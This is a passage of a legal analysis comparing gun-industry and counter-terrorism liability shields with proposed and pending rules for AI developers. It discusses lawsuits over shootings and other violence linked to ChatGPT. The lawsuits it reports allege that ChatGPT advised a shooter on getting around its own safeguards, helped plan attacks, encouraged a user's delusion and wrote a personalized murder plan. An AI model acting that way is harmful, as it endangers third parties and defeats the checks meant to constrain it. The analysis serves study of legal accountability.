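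Thousands of products and services now have this protection, which normally lasts five to eight years before renewal. It can cover entire security programmes. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists the programme at Petco Park, a baseball stadium in San Diego, as approved from May 2026 to April 2031. The department approved 75 technologies in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, and most of the stadiums hosting the 2026 football World Cup had active protection.

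### The Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017 a gunman fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into a concert crowd and killed 58 people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue. More than 2,500 people sued the company or threatened to, and in July 2018 MGM responded by suing victims. It asked federal judges only to declare that it owed them nothing.

MGM relied on the SAFETY Act certification that Homeland Security had given the concert's security firm, Contemporary Services Corporation. In its complaint, MGM Resorts (2018) cited a department regulation under which victims can sue only the seller of an approved service, not its buyers. MGM argued that the victims could not sue it because their claims concerned security at the concert. It also argued that the shooting counted as terrorism, because the statute requires an unlawful act, harm in the United States and weapons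 meant to cause mass injury, but no ideological motive.

Brian Finch, a lawyer in Washington, told the ABA Journal (*MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, 2018) that MGM's case was the first test of the Act and that MGM was wrong. Homeland Security had not designated the shooting as terrorism, and the security firm's certification did not cover MGM's own services at the hotel. Fortune (2018) noted that the FBI had not called the shooting terrorism either, because it had found no clear motive. MGM was right that the Act's definition of terrorism doesn't mention motive, but the definition does require the Secretary to determine that an act meets the requirements, so it is hard to see how a judge could rule without that determination.

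MGM settled, which left its reading of the Act unresolved. In September 2020 a court approved payments of $800 million to more than 4,400 victims and relatives (Ritter, *Judge approves $800 million Las Vegas shooting settlement*, 2020). MGM paid $49 million and its insurers paid the other $751 million (JURIST, *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims*, 2020). If MGM's argument had succeeded, the victims could have sued only the security firm, and could have recovered no more than the limit of the insurance that the department had required the firm to buy.

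### How the three shields compare

| | PLCAA | Government contractor defence | SAFETY Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | A suit over harm from criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | Approved specifications, a product that conforms to them, and disclosure of known dangers | Homeland Security approval, followed by an act of terrorism |
| Who examines the product | Nobody, for the purposes of the shield | Government purchasing officials | Homeland Security officials, who rely partly on the seller's own analyses |
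| What victims can still recover | Damages, if the suit fits one of six exceptions | Damages for departures from the specifications, or for features the government did not choose | With designation, compensation up to the insurance limit; with certification, usually nothing on a product claim unless the seller deceived the department |

A certified company may be better protected than a gun maker, because the gun maker's protection under PLCAA has more exceptions. But the company has to do more to earn its protection, and that protection expires.

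The SAFETY Act and PLCAA also protect different kinds of companies. In the Las Vegas shooting, the SAFETY Act covered the firm guarding the crowd, while PLCAA is meant to protect companies like those that made and sold the gunman's rifles. A developer whose chatbot helped someone plan a shooting is much closer to the rifle maker's position than to the security firm's.

### Which conditions could an AI developer meet?

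Disclosure is probably the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. Large developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, and they could give an agency the rest in confidence. Ramakrishnan worried that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers. Making protection depend on disclosure could reverse this, but only if developers are also required to look. Boyle's third condition would be a poor model because it covers only dangers the supplier already knows about. The SAFETY Act would be a better one because it makes hazard analysis compulsory.

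*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a similar bargain. A developer that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and fixes it could get a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

Officials could also approve individual safeguards. For example, a developer and an agency might agree that a filter must block a given share of requests for bomb-making instructions on a fixed set of tests. That requirement might be about as precise as the drawing of an escape hatch. A developer that later weakened the filter without permission would be in Fluor's position and lose its protection.

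Some AI products already meet the SAFETY Act's conditions. SecurityInfoWatch reports that the security company Evolv has obtained designation for an AI system that screens bags for weapons. The system performs one task, so officials can test it by putting weapons in bags and counting how many it finds.

A general-purpose model has no agreed specification of this sort. Nobody has written down how it should answer every possible request, so officials could not say whether it conforms. An agency that buys subscriptions to an ordinary chatbot is much like Scalia's official who orders helicopters by model number. But if the army ordered a model that must answer soldiers' questions about explosives, and one of those answers led to an accident, the developer could argue that the government had chosen the feature.

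The SAFETY Act's wording is a further obstacle, because a general-purpose model does not have the "specific purpose" of preventing terrorism. Officials also have to decide whether a technology is safe when people use it as intended, but the danger that chatbots will contribute to violence comes mostly from uses the developer did not intend.

Developers also change their models far more often than every five years. The Department of Homeland Security had to address significant modifications to approved technology in its rules for the Act, and with AI such modifications could become a constant problem. One solution would be to approve the developer's testing and monitoring programme instead of each model. The department already does something like this for stadiums, whose staff and equipment presumably change during the approval period.

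### Could developers buy enough insurance?

Suppliers can buy some protection through insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. One common type, technology errors and omissions insurance, might pay if someone sues a developer over a negligently built AI agent. Catastrophes are harder to insure because the possible losses are huge and nobody has good data on how likely they are.

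*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would have to carry insurance, and they would be liable for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. In return, nobody else would be liable and the law would cap how much the developer owed. The paper argues that a cap need not make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A company worth $10 billion could not pay for $100 billion of harm even without a cap. The paper therefore proposes a cap well above what the company could pay from its own resources.

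The SAFETY Act caps a supplier's liability at the amount of insurance it can buy at a tolerable price. That amount may be more than a small scanner maker is worth, but it could be far less than a very rich AI developer is worth. In the developer's case, the cap would deprive victims of money they might otherwise have received.

### Proposals for AI

Recent bills offer developers conditional protection without bringing AI under either of these two rules. In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect developers who publish safety and transparency reports and have not engaged in intentional or reckless conduct, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

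The RISE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would protect developers from suits over a model's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. It would not protect a developer whose customer used a chatbot to plan a shooting. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and a "model specification", which sets out how it should behave. The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. Unlike the specification in Boyle, this is one the developer writes alone and no official has to approve.

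California's SB 813 came closer to SAFETY Act certification. It would have given developers some legal immunity if they volunteered for testing by independent panels and passed. The bill stalled in 2025, but Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit behind it, told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a refined version would follow in 2026 with a different type of legal protection. Brennan's complaint about rubber stamps would apply here too, particularly if developers could choose their panel.

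## Are AI developers liable when users commit violence?

AI developers may be liable when users commit violence, but the law is unsettled. PLCAA lets gun makers end most suits over a customer's crime at an early stage. No similar statute protects AI developers, so victims can bring ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product, and dozens have. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted more than 50 suits in September over harm to ChatGPT users or people around them. Of these, 37 concern one school shooting in Canada. No jury has decided any of the suits described below, and most of the facts come from complaints, so they are allegations that the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove.

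### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and another relative at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to her former school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's safety staff had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed her account. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations fell short of its threshold for a referral, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). She then opened another account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police.

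The plaintiffs also allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that human reviewers recommended going to the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them to protect its reputation. Some of the suits say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. British Columbia's complaint says that Altman was among the executives who rejected the reviewers' advice. The complaint relies partly on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, so OpenAI's internal records will be important evidence.

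Seven families sued in April. Their suits accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). On 2 September, 30 more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints in federal court in San Francisco. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

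British Columbia then also sued OpenAI on 21 September, alleging negligence and an unsafe design. It wants the company to pay for the emergency response, mental health support and a replacement for the school, which the province is demolishing. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI detects and responds to threats of violence. The demand for public costs closely resembles Chicago's claim against the gun industry for its police and hospital bills. The province has one advantage over Chicago because it can point to a particular customer and a particular decision.

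OpenAI's reported defence so far is mostly about where the cases should be heard. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). American judges can dismiss a suit if another country's courts are available and clearly more convenient. The police, the survivors and the school are all in Canada, which helps OpenAI. But the people who decided not to call the police presumably worked in California, and British Columbia's own government has chosen San Francisco's courts, which makes OpenAI's position a little awkward. The location could also affect how much OpenAI might have to pay, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Winning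 these motions would not settle whether OpenAI was careless.

In early December the judge ordered OpenAI to make the shooter's conversations public, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the order covers the province's suit as well as those of the victims and families. The records may show whether ChatGPT actively helped the shooter. Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that is right, OpenAI will find it hard to blame her for bypassing them.

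### The Florida State University shooting

The Florida suits arise from an April 2025 attack near the student union that killed two people and injured several others. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with the murders, and he pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026.

Joshi says Ikner spent months talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly identified guns from photographs he uploaded and told him how to load and operate them (News4JAX, *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack*, 2026). Prosecutors say it also advised him on which gun and ammunition to use, and on where and when he would find the most potential victims (Fortune, 2026). Reese Gourley, a wounded student, separately sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, seeking compensation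 and punitive damages (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

The case differs from Tumbler Ridge mainly in what OpenAI knew. Joshi said in a statement that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. That means OpenAI knew some user would eventually attack someone, just as every gun maker knows some customer will. Nothing reported so far suggests that an OpenAI employee read Ikner's conversations before the shooting. In her complaint, Joshi instead argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, "to prevent a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", as quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

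OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to Law360, it has moved to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and that it had no duty to warn. These defences are separate, so even if a judge finds that a developer must sometimes warn people, OpenAI can still argue that nothing in these conversations should have triggered a warning.

The state of Florida is also suing OpenAI and Altman under its law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Besides the shooting, its complaint covers data collected from children, addiction, and errors that OpenAI allegedly played down. The Florida Attorney General's Office is also running a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read the chat logs. The Sandy Hook families used a consumer protection law to get past PLCAA. Florida has no similar immunity to overcome, but the trade-practices claim still helps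 because the state can challenge what OpenAI told the public about safety without first proving that the company owed the victims a duty.

### The murder plot and the stalker

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. With ChatGPT's encouragement, a woman in North Carolina allegedly came to believe that her husband was abusing her and meant to keep everything for himself in a divorce. ChatGPT then allegedly wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it.

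This complaint is about design and doesn't seem to require that anybody at OpenAI knew about the woman. If the allegation is accurate, what ChatGPT did is more serious than telling a student when a building is busy, because a murder plan has no innocent reading unless the user has disguised it as fiction. OpenAI could still argue, as it has in Florida, that it did not know of the plan and had no duty to warn. Those defences would help it much less against the claim that its product should never have written the plan.

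A fourth case, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), comes closest to gun law because its first claim is negligent entrustment, which PLCAA still allows against a gun seller who arms an obviously dangerous customer. The plaintiff is a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT. She says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which it acknowledged was "extremely serious and troubling", and that it then did nothing to restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

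The theory fits a hosted model fairly well. OpenAI supplied the service afresh each time the man logged in, so it had many chances to stop after the warning, whereas a gun shop cannot take back a gun it has handed over. A judge might object that entrustment concerns physical things such as cars and guns, but that objection seems weak if the rule exists to keep suppliers from handing something useful for violence to a person they know to be dangerous.

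### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Plaintiffs often prefer product liability because they can argue that a product is defective without proving what its makers knew or intended. But they first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product.

The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The parties settled in January 2026 without a trial.

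That distinction goes back to older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. Under this approach, a missing age check or alarm for violent plans might be a product defect, while a single wrong or harmful sentence might not. The line is hard to draw for chatbots because their sentences result from their design. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit with this problem. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, say that ChatGPT's design led it to isolate him from other people before his suicide, and their evidence is largely what ChatGPT wrote to him.

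If a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff must show that it was defective. California has two tests for design defects. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the jury weighs the danger of the design against its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. If the second test applied in a Florida State case, the plaintiff might propose a model that flags a user who asks about loading a gun, the busiest hour at the student union and the publicity that mass shootings attract. OpenAI could answer that such a model would also flag hunters, novelists and worried students. Each side would need figures for missed attacks and false alarms, and OpenAI holds most of the data.

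The attacker's crime does not automatically defeat a design-defect claim against an AI developer. PLCAA treats the crime as the sole cause of the harm in gun cases, but no statute does so for AI, so a judge or jury must decide whether the crime was the danger that a better design would have reduced. A plaintiff suing a chatbot's developer could make an argument like the one New Orleans once made, that guns should fire only for their owners.

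Failure to warn is a weaker claim in most of these cases. In product law, it means the maker did not tell users about a hidden danger, as when a drug company leaves a side effect off the label. A warning that ChatGPT can help people plan shootings would not have deterred someone who wanted that help. It might have mattered to a user who was becoming delusional, or to his family, which is probably why the claim appears in the stalking suit. The *Garcia* judge let the mother's failure-to-warn claim proceed, but the person who died in that case was the user who needed the warning, not someone the user had attacked.

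### Must a developer alert the police?

American law generally does not require people to prevent crimes by others. For example, someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder has no legal duty to warn anyone. The exceptions apply to people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

The leading case is *Tarasoff*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1976. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned her before he killed her. The court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, though calling the police may be enough.

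ChatGPT's users confide in it much as patients confide in therapists, and OpenAI can review what they write. But therapists are trained to judge danger and see only a few dozen patients, each of whom they have agreed to treat, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. In 1980 the court that decided *Tarasoff* refused to hold a county liable for releasing a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable person to warn. The contents of Van Rootselaar's conversations could therefore be decisive, since the families' argument is much stronger if she named her school. A Florida appeals court rejected the *Tarasoff* rule altogether in 1991, so Joshi may have a harder time on this point than the Canadian families.

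People who take on the job of protecting others can also be liable for doing it carelessly, if this increases the danger or if others rely on them. OpenAI chose to scan for violent plans and have staff review them, so the families could argue that it took on this job and did it carelessly. OpenAI could reply that its review left nobody worse off than if it had never looked. If looking for violent plans creates a duty, developers also have a reason to look less, which is close to Ramakrishnan's worry about discouraging safety testing. A court could avoid this by requiring developers of hosted models to make reasonable efforts to look, but that would be a larger step.

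The best objection to a broad duty to report users is the number of false alarms. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning a shooting. A filter that catches all 50 and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would give the police 50,050 names. Nearly all of those people would have done nothing worse than write a crime story or say something stupid while angry. This is a good reason not to require developers to report everything a filter flags. The objection is much weaker if developers must report only when trained reviewers have read a conversation and recommended a referral, as they allegedly did here, because that duty would produce far fewer reports.

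Even then, the plaintiffs must prove that a report would have made a difference. British Columbia says the police would have averted the shooting. To assess that, a jury would need to know what the police could lawfully have done in June 2025 with a set of violent conversations, and whether those actions would still have mattered eight months later.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbot output?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A social network, for example, is generally not liable for a murder plan that a user posts. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider.

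The wording of Section 230 is a serious problem for developers because their own systems compose the answers to users' questions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that the law's protection would not reach text an AI system generates, and the two members of Congress who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, at the user's request. That argument might work for a chatbot that quotes a web page, but it is unconvincing for a "personalized plan", which by definition nobody had written before. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked for the *Garcia* case to be dismissed, so that ruling leaves the question open.

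The Tumbler Ridge suits raise a different version of the problem. The failure-to-report claim is mainly about what Van Rootselaar typed, which is information provided by someone other than OpenAI. OpenAI might therefore argue that the families want to hold it liable for how it handled a user's content.

A 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, makes a Section 230 defense difficult. Two men had used a modelling website to lure women to fake auditions, where they drugged and raped them. One victim sued the site's owner for not warning users, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, since the owner could have given a warning without removing or editing any content. OpenAI could likewise have called the police without doing either. It could distinguish the case on the ground that the website's owner had allegedly learned of the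 rapists from an outside source, while OpenAI learned of Van Rootselaar by monitoring its own users. This distinction would not help in the stalking suit, because there the victim warned the company.

### Does the First Amendment?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech, even offensive or dangerous speech. Joshi has told the Florida court that free speech does not protect OpenAI from liability, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

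It is unclear whose speech a chatbot's answer would be, since the user did not write it and the developer did not know what it would say. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, which may be the better argument for developers. People have a strong interest in asking about guns, poisons and famous murders without the state deciding what they may read.

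If courts treat the output as speech, then even output that encourages crime is normally protected unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A chatbot's answer to a factual question about a gun would easily keep that protection. Detailed help with a crime may not. In the 1990s a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after following a manual called *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. No developer will concede that about a chatbot, so the case helps the North Carolina plaintiff only by showing that instructions for murder are not immune from liability merely because they consist of words.

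Free speech is a poor defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim is about what the company failed to do after reading a conversation. The claim would be the same even if ChatGPT had refused every request.

### Did OpenAI aid and abet the shootings?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". The phrase comes from the general tort rule on helping wrongdoers, which applies only if the helper knew of the wrong. The Supreme Court's decisions on Twitter and Smith & Wesson interpret federal statutes, so they do not bind courts applying state tort law. But they draw on the same tradition, and judges are likely to consult them.

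Those decisions require active help intended to make the crime succeed. The Florida allegations don't seem to meet this test. OpenAI offered Ikner the same service it offered everyone, and no one has shown that its staff knew about him.

Tumbler Ridge is a closer case because OpenAI knew about one dangerous user, whereas Twitter and the gun makers did not. Its product was also less passive than Twitter's, since it allegedly answered her questions one by one. But OpenAI closed her account, which is the opposite of helping, and its decision not to call the police was inaction. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI actively helped her through her second account, but they would probably need to show that someone at the company knew the account was hers. Having her plans in the model's conversation history would not be enough unless courts attribute what a model processes to the company that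 runs it, which no court has clearly done.

Even if OpenAI was reckless, it is very hard to believe that the company wanted the shooting to happen. The morphine seller in *Direct Sales* made money from each illegal sale and pushed for more, whereas OpenAI had nothing comparable to gain from one violent teenager.

The stalking case may be the strongest of the group on this theory. A company that receives a credible warning about a named user, agrees that it is serious and keeps serving him resembles a gun maker that supplies a dealer it knows to be breaking the law. The Supreme Court left open whether such a gun maker is liable, though it was sceptical.

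Losing on aiding and abetting would not end any of these suits. Mexico needed that theory only because PLCAA had blocked its negligence claims. AI plaintiffs can sue for negligence directly, which requires them to prove that OpenAI owed a duty, was careless and so caused the harm, but not that it wanted to help. For a design claim, they may not even need to prove carelessness. Conduct that doesn't meet the Supreme Court's test for aiding and abetting can therefore still be negligent. Congress or the states could change this by passing laws that shield developers from liability.

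### One attacker, one rifle and one chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a man passes a background check, buys a rifle from a licensed shop and kills several people at a cinema three weeks later. During those weeks, he asks a hosted chatbot how to clear a jammed rifle, when the cinema is fullest and how long the police usually take to arrive. In the second week, he also tells it that the people at the cinema deserve to die.

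| | Rifle maker | Gun shop | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | An order from a distributor | The man, his form and the result of his check | His whole conversation, if a filter or reviewer looked |
| What it could refuse | Supply to distributors or shops with bad records | The sale | Particular answers, or the account |
| What it could report | Nothing about him, since it never had his name | Odd behaviour at the counter | His words, with whatever account details it holds |
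| What victims could sue for | Little beyond a knowing breach of a law on selling or marketing guns | Negligent entrustment, or a knowing breach of a gun law | Negligence, defective design, failure to warn and perhaps aiding and abetting |

The developer knew, or could have known, the most about the user's intentions. It also had the most chances to act, because it served him for three weeks, while the shop met him once. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of the developer than of the rifle maker.

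Small changes in the facts would change this analysis. If he had asked only about the jammed rifle, the developer would have known less than the shop, which at least knew that he owned one. If the shop assistant had heard him say that the people at the cinema deserved to die, the victims would have a good case against the shop, and PLCAA would not bar it. If a reviewer at the developer had read that sentence and closed the account without telling anyone, the case would look much like Tumbler Ridge.

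Causation is harder to prove against the chatbot's developer than against the rifle's manufacturer. The man could not have carried out this shooting without a rifle, but he could have found the cinema's busy hours on a map app and learned to clear a jam from a video. The developer can fairly ask what its answers added, and victims may struggle to reply unless the logs show that the chatbot gave him a plan he could not have made himself or talked him out of his doubts. Yet under present law victims can more easily bring a claim against the developer, because PLCAA bars most claims against the manufacturer.

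## Should AI developers get a liability shield?

There is a decent case for limiting what an AI developer might owe after a catastrophe, but a much weaker one for the broad protection some politicians have proposed. American legislators have introduced some bills that would stop victims from suing developers in certain cases, and others that would make such suits easier to win. None of the bills shielding developers has become law.

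### What Illinois considered and what it passed

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers of very large AI models from liability for "critical harms", meaning very large disasters. To qualify, a developer must have published two documents about safety and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026.

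A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come either from somebody making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

No shooting described so far would count, so the bill would have left the suits over shootings untouched. Tumbler Ridge had far fewer than 100 victims. The Las Vegas attack was far larger, but guns are not on the list of weapons. The bill would also have created an odd threshold. If a careless developer's model helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon, the victims could sue the developer for negligence if 99 people were seriously injured, but not if 100 were.

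One of the two documents is a safety and security protocol, which summarises how the developer tests its models, which results would worry the developer, how it limits the danger and how it protects the weights. The protocol must state whether the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer doesn't have to use them. The other is a transparency report, which summarises the test results for the particular model. The developer can redact trade secrets from both. The developer must also have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this wording would let a developer ignore its protocol after release, when most of the monitoring of a hosted model happens.

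A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a US federal agency test its models, or by accepting the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice under that article in 2025, so the Illinois bill might have given them immunity for a commitment they had made the year before. This helps to explain why Weil called the bill's requirement so weak.

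OpenAI's support for SB 3444 was a notable change for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Despite this support, the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May 2026, returned the bill to its Assignments Committee without a vote, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

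Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a rival bill, SB 3261, in the Illinois General Assembly a day before Cunningham filed his. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Providers of chatbots with at least a million monthly users would have had to publish child safety plans and report children's deaths and injuries to the state. The House version, by Representative Daniel Didech, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers and $50,000 for chatbot providers.

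SB 3261 was still in committee in mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Edly-Allen and Didech then succeeded with a milder bill, SB 315, which left out the ban on deploying dangerous models and the rules on children. Five senators and no House members voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Springfield Business Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

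SB 315, now called the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no liability shield. Developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue must publish a safety framework from 2028, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the Act, but it preserves their existing rights. A bereaved family could still sue for negligence, and might use the developer's breach of its own framework as evidence. OpenAI had backed a bill that offered immunity in return for disclosure, but ended up supporting SB 315, which requires disclosure and outside audits without granting immunity.

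### What Congress has in front of it

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This goes further than SB 3444 because it sets no minimum number of victims and would not require developers to do anything in return.

On a broad reading, this would end the Tumbler Ridge suits, which rest on state law. But the same framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. It is also unclear what "penalize" covers. A fine is a penalty, and punitive damages probably are too, but an order to pay funeral costs looks more like compensation. If Congress copied this wording, judges might spend years interpreting it, as they have with the word "applicable"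 in PLCAA.

The framework is only advice. It follows a December 2025 executive order, which came after Congress had failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The RISE Act, which covers errors in professional work, is much narrower. Suppose an engineer relies on a model that overlooks a crack in a bridge. If the developer had published the required documents, the client could still sue the engineer, but not the developer. Under the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a reckless developer gets no protection. A developer that finds a serious new kind of failure must also update its documents within 30 days, or lose its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the bill, denied in her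 office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that it was "blanket immunity for AI". Her denial seems fair, because the client can still sue the engineer. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows that the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, six months after it was supposed to take effect.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead expand liability. It would treat every AI system as a product and let victims sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, false promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict.

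The bill also covers defects that make a product dangerous when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. PLCAA bars such claims about guns when the misuse was a deliberate crime. Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim of the Florida State shooting could argue that OpenAI should have expected somebody to plan an attack with ChatGPT and designed it accordingly. The victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Obeying safety regulations would count in the developer's favour but wouldn't settle the case, while breaking them would make the product defective with respect to the relevant risk.

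Developers could not use their terms of service to escape this liability. *S. 2937* (2025) would let states pass stronger laws and would apply to suits filed after it passes, even over earlier harm. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can already sue. The comparison works better for a chatbot that harms its own user than for one whose user attacks other people. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists no votes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) is a similar state bill.

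More proposals followed in October 2026. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The people a shooter injures are also third parties. Hawley is a Republican, and his position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

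Senate negotiators have also discussed a compromise that would create a federal duty to design safe AI products, as Rozen (2026) reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The effect on victims depends largely on what counts as a state AI law. Overriding SB 315 would have little direct effect on them, but overriding negligence law whenever the defendant is an AI developer would in effect create a liability shield.

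### The proposals beside PLCAA

| | PLCAA | Illinois SB 3444 | White House framework | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Gun makers, sellers and their trade associations | Developers of the largest models | AI developers generally | Developers whose models professionals use |
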